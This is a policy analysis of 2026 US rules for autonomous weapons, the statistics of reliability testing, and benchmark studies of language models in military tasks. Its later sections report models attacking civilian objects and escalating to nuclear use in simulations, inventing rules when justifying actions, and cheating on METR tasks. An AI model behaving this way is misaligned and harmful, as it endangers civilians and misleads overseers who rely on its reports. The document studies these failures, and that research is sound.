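Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs a legal review when a military service buys or modifies it, even if it is exempt from senior review. The review must cover all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires many other states to review new weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts reviews as a matter of policy.

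A reviewing lawyer usually asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The last question is easy for a rifle, because the soldier decides where to point it, but for a drone that chooses among vehicles, the answer depends on how well its software tells a tank from a tractor. The lawyer therefore needs test data from an engineer. If the tests took place only in open country, the lawyer has little basis for approving the drone's use in a town. The directive sets no maximum error rate, and the legal review cannot supply one because the law of war does not contain one either.

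The Pentagon now wants some of these reviews to go much faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memo of 28 September 2026 treats delay as a risk in itself and calls for lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a net gun that resembles one already in service, but it would be a short time for a weapon with new targeting software unless the test data arrived complete and well organized.

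### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the director oversees the testing standards for autonomous weapons, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether weapons under the office's oversight have met the standards. In 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that roughly halved the office's staff. The directive's requirements did not change, but fewer people were left to check that the services met them. This is especially a problem for autonomous weapons, because they need repeated testing as their software changes.

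Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which introduced the "any lawful use" clause, also told the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. It created a Barrier Removal Board to clear obstacles to AI projects. The board's effect on safety depends on whether it treats testing requirements as obstacles. The effect of the 30-day rule is more predictable, because it limits how long a model can be tested before staff start to use it. A month is enough time to run thousands of prompts, but not to find out how officers' habits change once they rely on the answers.

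In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly posed a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He did not estimate either risk.

In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg obtained it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reproduces Bloomberg's account. The doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

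The same document warns commanders against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future, but the doctrine suggests that the Pentagon regards its current practice as temporary. A change in doctrine does not exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09, but it may influence which weapons the services ask for and what level of judgement an official considers "appropriate".

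### The June memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. As of early December, no updated directive or announcement about the deadline had become public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text is therefore the latest one that outsiders can examine.

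In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote that the update could radically change American policy on AI in warfare. The memorandum gives few clues about how. It calls for "deliberate adoption" that respects the chain of command, which could justify either looser or tighter rules. Just Security made more modest recommendations, which were that the Pentagon keep the basic structure, explain what counts as a specific target group, and say where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit.

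The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each term. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not built for. These definitions are sensible, but neither includes a figure. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle once in 50 flights and one that does so once in 50,000 could both count as reliable, depending on the performance required.

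The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which may provide more detail. The two officials who receive the methods will review them before any publication, so the public may see only part of them. The memorandum calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are available. These provisions address the kind of failure that the Pentagon feared from Anthropic, but they do not reduce the errors that a model makes when its supplier is fully cooperative.

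The memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its guidance. That guidance included a framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove people from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The published text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex that might. Congress had separately declared, in the authorization act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. Trump's memorandum cannot repeal that provision, but the provision is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition.

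### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. He said that Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt quickly, and that no single type of drone wins wars, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for the Pentagon to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and for the command to reach its first stage of operation by 1 October 2027.

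It is unclear how much say Congress will have. Vincent wrote that Congress must authorize a new command of this kind by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander and the special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. The November memo notes that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

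Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would authorize a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget, career fields and power to conduct operational tests. As of early October, only the committee's bill contained this provision. It would help organize and pay for autonomous weapons but sets no conditions for them to meet.

The command responsible for fielding drones quickly would also run the trials that show whether they work. The existing services already conduct their own operational tests, so this would not be a new kind of conflict of interest, but it does make the central test office more important as an outside check, after Hegseth cut that office's staff. The workload is also likely to grow, because the day after Hegseth's speech the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of several autonomous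 systems by fiscal 2028, including combat vehicles and "autonomous fires". Some of these may count as semi-autonomous, but any that choose their own targets when attacking will need senior review.

### What the GAO found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of military AI projects on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten projects' uses include identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR article, describes the officials' main answers.

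Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets, six guidelines from 2021 that cover oversight, verification and monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo, which does not bind the department as an instruction would.

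The six officials who reported risks may run better projects than the other four, because a careful team should identify risks. "Don't know" is a worrying answer from an official who helps to build a weapon, but somebody may still monitor the system. The four officials who reported unaligned requirements gave stronger evidence, because they had little reason to admit the problem if it didn't exist.

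Ten officials are also too few to support an estimate for the whole Pentagon. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent of projects (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The survey can still establish that the problem exists in several projects, which is useful because the Pentagon's public statements would not reveal it. The survey measured whether teams followed guidelines, not how often their systems make mistakes. A system could confuse buses with launchers even if its team followed all the tenets, and it could work well if the team ignored them.

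The staffing figures are more reliable because they are counts. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten positions in its Responsible AI Division, which helps teams learn the guidelines. By February 2026 it had filled three, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials told the GAO that better access to people with this expertise would help them. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the understaffing and define more clearly the responsibilities of the office in charge of AI oversight. The Pentagon agreed, but as of 22 October it had done neither.

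Under Directive 3000.09, the three officials must verify that an autonomous weapon that uses AI is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy before they approve it. If the teams that build weapons can't find anyone to explain what this means, the officials may end up checking forms that were filled in without much care.

### Whether the rules set a threshold

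Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum error rate, minimum number of trials or required level of statistical confidence. Tests must establish reliability to "a sufficient standard" that takes account of the potential consequences of an unintended attack. The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still performs its mission. The definition explicitly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

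There are good reasons not to set a single numerical limit on errors in a general policy. A defensive gun that fires at the wrong object over an empty ocean may only waste ammunition, while a drone that makes the same mistake in a town may kill a family. A limit strict enough for the drone could keep a useful gun out of service. Each weapon also has its own performance requirements, which can include numbers the manufacturer must meet, so the Pentagon may have demanding thresholds for particular weapons that it doesn't publish. It has some reason to keep them secret, because an enemy who knew how a weapon fails could exploit the weakness.

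However, the directive also provides for more general standards. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The current under secretary is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic. His office now also includes the Pentagon's chief AI office, which leads the "pace-setting projects" of the January strategy, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The same official is therefore responsible for both setting minimum standards and moving faster. He might do both jobs well, but when they conflict, he has a deadline for moving faster and no published figure for the minimum standards.

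The current public rules specify which officials must be satisfied and what they must examine. This has some value, because a programme manager without test results cannot honestly complete the process, and the officials who sign know that investigators may read their approval after an accident. But two sets of officials could examine the same results, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the directive.

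Congress could get closer to a measurable standard without setting a single acceptable error rate for all weapons. It already receives an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons. It could require that report to state, for each approval, the error rate officials accepted, the test conditions and the number of trials, in a classified annex if necessary. Officials could still choose a lenient figure, but they would have to record it before the weapon was used.

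## How much testing a reliability claim needs

If officials reported an error rate and a number of trials for each weapon they approved, Congress could use a short calculation to check whether the trials supported the rate. Demonstrating a very low error rate takes far more testing than most people would guess, and the calculation depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

### Tests with no failures

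Suppose the Army flies its tank-hunting drone many times and the drone never attacks the wrong thing. How high could the failure rate still be? Call the chance of a failure on any one flight p. The chance that one flight succeeds is then 1 − p, and if the flights are independent, the chance that n flights in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the Army can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p once this chance falls to 5 per cent:

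(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes at least 299 flights without a failure. For 0.1 per cent it takes 2,995, and the documentation for `reliability`, a Python library for engineers, gives the same figure. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

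| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14 per cent |
| 149 | 2 per cent (1 in 50) |
| 299 | 1 per cent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent |
| about 150,000 | 0.002 per cent (1 in 50,000) |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a drone with a true failure rate of 1 per cent or more would get through 299 flights without a failure at most one time in 20. The probability that the drone's failure rate is below 1 per cent may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the Army knew before the test. Good evidence from an earlier version could justify fewer flights, but the number needed would then depend heavily on how much weight the testers gave to that evidence.

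A single failure invalidates the claim. For one-shot devices such as missiles, ReliaSoft's guidance on reliability testing gives a more general equation that lets testers choose how many failures to allow. If they allow one, they need 473 flights to support the same 1 per cent claim. They have to choose in advance, because adding flights after each failure until the total looks acceptable would make the result too optimistic.

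Good weapons can also fail these tests. A drone that fails once in 1,000 flights has a tenth of the failure rate that the 1 per cent standard allows, yet it has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 flights. People who worry about delay can fairly object that a strict test of modest size will hold back some weapons that deserve to pass.

Testing alone is an impractical way to demonstrate the lowest failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by the same method would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for some 340 years. Aircraft engineers therefore also analyse how each component can fail and how the failures combine. Such analysis is much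 harder for a system that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody can list its components' functions in the same way.

### When targets are rare

A system with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the things it marks. Suppose a decision-support system examines 100,000 vehicles in drone footage, of which 1,000 are rocket launchers. It correctly marks 950 of the launchers, or 95 per cent. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it also marks 990 of the other 99,000 vehicles, so slightly more than half of its marks are wrong.

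| Targets among 100,000 objects | False positive rate | Targets marked | Other objects marked | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 per cent | 950 | 990 | 49 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 950 | 99 | 91 per cent |
| 100 | 0.1 per cent | 95 | 100 | 49 per cent |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the system in the top row as 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies 98,960 of the 100,000 vehicles correctly. But a system that never marked any vehicle as a launcher would also be 99 per cent accurate, because 99,000 of the vehicles are not launchers.

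Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent makes about nine marks in ten correct. The bottom row shows that an army could easily lose this improvement by moving the same system, with unchanged software, from a front line to a region where launchers are ten times rarer. About half the marks would then be wrong again.

To show that the false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers must run the system on nearly 3,000 objects that are not targets without a single false alarm. Those objects should resemble what the system will encounter, such as buses, cranes and lorries carrying pipes. Designers can usually reduce false positives by requiring a closer match before the system marks an object, but the system will then miss more real launchers. The tolerable number of wrong marks depends on whether anyone checks them properly before a strike, and on how the harm from errors compares with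 the harm from going without the system.

### Repeated trials and shared faults

The failure-free formula is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the Army's 300 flights consist of ten at each of 30 sites. If the drone's performance depends mostly on the site, the ten flights at each one are close to repeats of a single trial. The Army then has about 30 independent results, which support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

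AI systems do behave somewhat like this. METR, a Californian research nonprofit, describes repeated runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5 was run as an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps through software. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied only on the remaining third. Repeating a task that GPT-5 always passes would therefore reveal almost nothing about the ones it always fails. For the same reason, METR (2026) estimates that measuring performance at 99 per cent success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. That is almost exactly the number from the formula, but METR adds that the tasks must be varied and realistic enough to include whatever would make the AI fail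 in actual use.

A second problem is that every copy of a model has the same faults. Imagine 1,000 drones that each fly once a day and make an error on 1 per cent of flights. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will err on a typical day and almost never more than 25. But if they share software that fails only in a certain kind of haze, which occurs one day in a hundred, all 1,000 will err on that day and none on the other 99. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but a commander who could probably contain ten errors a day might not survive 1,000 at once.

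Using the same software in every system also has advantages. Evidence about one copy applies to every copy, whereas ammunition testers must allow for bad batches. Engineers can correct a fault everywhere with one update, provided they notice it in time.

Running several copies of a model and comparing their answers gives little protection against errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that used the same model on forecasting questions. At that correlation, ten agents contribute as much as about 1.4 independent forecasters, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

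Buying the second model from a different company helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may reflect tempting wrong answers or mistakes in the answer key, but similar overlap appears when models write programs. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues combined programs from five models by majority vote and got less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed.

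People also make the same mistakes as each other. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers from two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. So an army cannot assume that soldiers with the same training err independently either. But it can measure how much a model's errors overlap with those of its backup or its human reviewers.

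### Enemies, new places and new versions

Random trials estimate how often a system fails in the conditions that testers sampled, but an enemy can seek out the conditions that make it fail. Suppose a drone misidentifies one scene in 1,000 because of a particular arrangement of netting over a lorry. An enemy that discovers this can put the same netting on every lorry, and the drone will then fail much more often than the 0.1 per cent measured in testing. The Pentagon's directive is therefore right to require tests against an adaptive enemy. Those tests should probably include a team that tries to make the weapon fail, and record how long the team takes to succeed as well as how often the weapon fails in random trials. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their study, so it does not help much with this problem.

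Performance can also change greatly with the kind of task, even when no enemy interferes. METR found that the tasks AI models could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research, partly because the models perceived images poorly. A military equivalent might be a model that summarizes typed reports well but misreads photographs of handwritten ones. Its record on typed reports would be evidence only of how well it summarizes typed reports.

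Test results become less relevant when engineers update a model. An update may fix one fault and introduce another, and testers cannot tell from the version number how much of the old evidence still applies. The software around a model can also affect its scores. When METR (2026) moved its tests to a new software framework, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old one. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run and check its tests on a single model, and it has not published results for every major release. The Pentagon has a rule to adopt new models within 30 days of release, so it will have to either test unusually quickly or rely partly on evidence about models it has already replaced.

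After each update, testers can rerun every case that an earlier version failed and concentrate new trials on the functions that the engineers changed. This takes less work than a complete retest, but it gives weaker evidence if the engineers retrained the whole model, since they may not know which functions changed.

### What simulation can replace

Nobody will fly a drone 150,000 times to test it, but a computer could simulate that many flights. Simulation is a good way to find failures because engineers can combine fog, jamming and a crowded road, which would be dangerous to stage, vary one condition at a time, and repeat the whole set after every update. A failure in a realistic simulation is worth investigating even if no real drone has failed that way.

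A simulation with no failures is harder to interpret, because it can include only the conditions that its builders thought of and modelled correctly. If they never considered that wet canvas might look like armour to a heat sensor, a drone could pass a million simulated flights and still attack a market stall in the rain.

Real trials can check a simulator, but the number of trials limits what the simulator can establish. The real failure rate can't exceed the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which simulation and reality disagree. Suppose the Army runs 299 real flights, simulates each one, and finds that the outcomes always match. It can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that disagreements occur on less than 1 per cent of flights. Even after a million simulated flights without a failure, this reasoning supports only a claim that the real failure rate is below about 1 per cent.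 The Army could have made the same claim after 299 successful real flights without a simulator.

To claim more, the Army needs independent reasons to trust the simulator. It may have them for a missile's flight path, because engineers understand the physics and have decades of measurements. It has much weaker reasons to trust a simulation of how civilians will behave or what an enemy will try next. Testing language models on office work is easier, because testers can give a model real documents and the software that staff use, but the officers who will act on its answers are still difficult to simulate.

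### Success half the time and four times in five

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how capable AI agents have become. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success, and its 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons are in human working time, and the model may finish much faster.

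Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the following values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. METR had last updated the page in May, so the newest models are missing.

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
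| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

The 80 per cent horizon is about four to ten times shorter than the 50 per cent one. The two measures can also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50 per cent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 per cent horizon, though the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise.

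METR reports that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. In 2026, the 80 per cent horizon grew faster than forecasters expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts surveyed that spring predicted that the best 80 per cent horizon would rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had finished, METR published an 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos. The jump reflects when METR added the model rather than 18 days of progress, but it is still evidence that the 80 per cent horizon is improving as well as the 50 per cent one.

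All these figures have serious limits. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which affects the 50 per cent horizon for Mythos. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Models can also cheat on the tasks. Metavert reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and that METR considered neither measurement robust.

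METR reads the 80 per cent horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50 per cent horizon, so it is not a separate measurement of reliability either. As an experiment, METR (2026) changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6, which had failed a few very easy tasks, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This nearly doubled the model's 80 per cent horizon, to over two hours, but lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper. METR also found that other reasonable curves could as much as double 80 per cent horizons. The gap between the two horizons is probably real, but its size depends partly on the choice of curve.

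An 80 per cent success rate would be far too low for many military tasks, but METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, with mistakes in far fewer than 1 per cent of them. If 2 per cent of the tasks were impossible because of design errors, even a perfect model would score only 98 per cent, and METR would have to estimate its 99 per cent horizon as zero. METR expects that true horizons at higher success rates have followed a similar trend, which is plausible but is an extrapolation.

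### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. They left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of data, and deliberately made software tools fail. They also asked the models how confident they were in their work.

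The researchers found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months, although accuracy had risen considerably. The improvement was moderate on customer service tasks and very slight on general ones. Given identical instructions, models often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased a request. Two officers in a headquarters could therefore ask the same question in different words and get answers of different quality.

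Recent models are better calibrated, which means that when they report 80 per cent confidence, they are right closer to 80 per cent of the time. But on the general tasks, they have not become noticeably better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that reports 80 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help an officer with time to check only one answer in five decide which one to check.

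The study scored safety separately, based on how often the models broke rules, such as by charging a customer the wrong amount, and how much harm each violation would cause. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues kept this score out of their overall average because an average could make an agent look good even if it behaved safely 99 per cent of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1 per cent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise finds that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A weapon's failure rate therefore needs to be broken down by severity, and the worst failures need the most trials to measure because they are the rarest.

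The finding that reliability has barely improved seems to conflict with METR's result that 80 per cent horizons have grown about as fast as 50 per cent ones, in large part because the two teams measured different things. METR fixes the success rate and measures how long the tasks can get. Rabanser and colleagues keep the tasks fixed and use measures they designed to be independent of accuracy. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed, and they average this score over all the tasks. A model that succeeds on 20 per cent of runs at every task scores 0.36, and so does one that succeeds on 80 per cent, even though it fails only a quarter as often.

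Reliability has risen with capability in the sense that models now fail less often at tasks of a given difficulty. They have improved much less at behaving the same way when a task is repeated and at giving users a usable warning when an answer is wrong. The evidence for this comes from only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and another AI model judged the safety violations. Newer models might do better. But neither team has shown that any model reaches, even on civilian tasks, the 99 or 99.9 per cent success rate that a weapon might need.

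Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability as an agent gets more autonomy. They would not accept an agent acting alone if it succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, though the same agent may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work.

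## Test results for language models in military tasks

METR and Rabanser's team tested models on civilian work. Other researchers have questioned language models about the law of war, let them choose targets in simulated conflicts, and asked them to lead or advise countries in imaginary nuclear crises. The results depend heavily on the design of the test. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in one study and in every English-language run of another.

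### Knowledge of military rules

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know the rules that bind American forces. The researchers had Claude, GPT and Gemini models draft 519 multiple-choice questions from official texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and people then checked the questions against those texts. In one question, an attack is likely to cause 15 civilian casualties, and the model being tested must choose the main limit on the attack. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that the unit must take feasible precautions.

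The researchers tested 21 models on the questions, most of them small or fairly old. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Guessing among the three options would score about 33 per cent. Even the stronger models did worse on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on questions about fixed rules, such as when a unit may fire.

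A score of 95 per cent is hard to judge because the researchers did not give the test to officers or military lawyers. The questions also vary in importance. One is about how an ethics official should respond to a query about an admiral's or general's financial disclosure, and a wrong answer to it lowers a model's score about as much as a wrong answer about civilian deaths.

Refusals, which worried the D.C. Circuit, were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, on nine questions (1.7 per cent), and most models refused none. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered some refusals, and Qwen declined questions about the law of neutrality. Johns and colleagues counted any reply that did not match an answer option as a refusal, so a few of the refusals may have been formatting errors. But they screened the questions to keep out violence, and models would probably refuse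 more often if asked to plan an actual attack.

The paper also reports that some models invented rules or constraints when asked to justify an action. An officer who relied on an invented rule might approve an unlawful strike or call off a lawful one. However, the paper gives no count or examples, and the scored test only required models to choose an answer, so the finding is better treated as an observation than as a measured failure rate.

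### Choosing targets in simulated conflicts

A model can state a rule correctly and still break it when trying to win. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations, set in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for countries in conflict over several turns. It counts how often the models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and measures how much civilian harm they would tolerate, using a casualty value adapted from military doctrine.

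All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm as the conflicts went on, with the average casualty value of their actions rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

GPT-4o tied for the best score on the ARMOR 2025 quiz, but it was also one of the models that attacked civilian objects. A buyer who relied on the quiz alone would therefore learn little about how the model chooses targets. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model partly means choosing a level of legal and moral risk, which seems right given the gap between Llama and Gemini.

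The simulations don't show how often a real planning tool would propose an unlawful strike. The models chose from a catalogue of actions that included attacks on civilian objects, and no lawyer reviewed their choices. An army could remove such attacks from the catalogue, but that would not prevent an attack on a hospital mistakenly labelled as a barracks. Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict the behaviour of models adapted for military use.

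### Escalation in simulated nuclear crises

The best-known early study is Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). The language models it tested ran invented countries, and most of them escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

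In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

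At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

The press widely reported the 95 per cent figure, in slightly different forms. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported it as the share of simulations in which the models used nuclear weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a summary from Payne's university, gave it as the share in which they threatened to use them. Payne's paper reports 95 per cent both for tactical nuclear use and for games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

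The 95 per cent figure is easy to misread because it is a share of games, not of choices. An average game contained about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.9^31 ≈ 0.96). A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, interprets Payne's data as showing that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions. That rate is still far too high for a real adviser, but it is much lower than 95 per cent.

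The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths were not part of any victory condition. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against the other two models, largely because it held back.

The LessWrong critique focuses on another rule, which simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Gemini chose one of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks, and the other two happened when accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Accidents could also turn a nuclear demonstration into a tactical strike, so some of the tactical strikes in the count may also have been accidental.

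Accidents can't explain why the models never made a concession, and they are unlikely to account for the whole effect of deadlines. The deadline effect is probably the most useful finding for anyone testing a military model, because it suggests that a model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may behave differently under time pressure. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he could not fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's other details.

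### A larger test with repeated questions

Nobody appears to have published an exact replication of Payne's games. The closest is a much larger test by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that sells AI software to the military. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed country must decide how far to escalate. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, then gave every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

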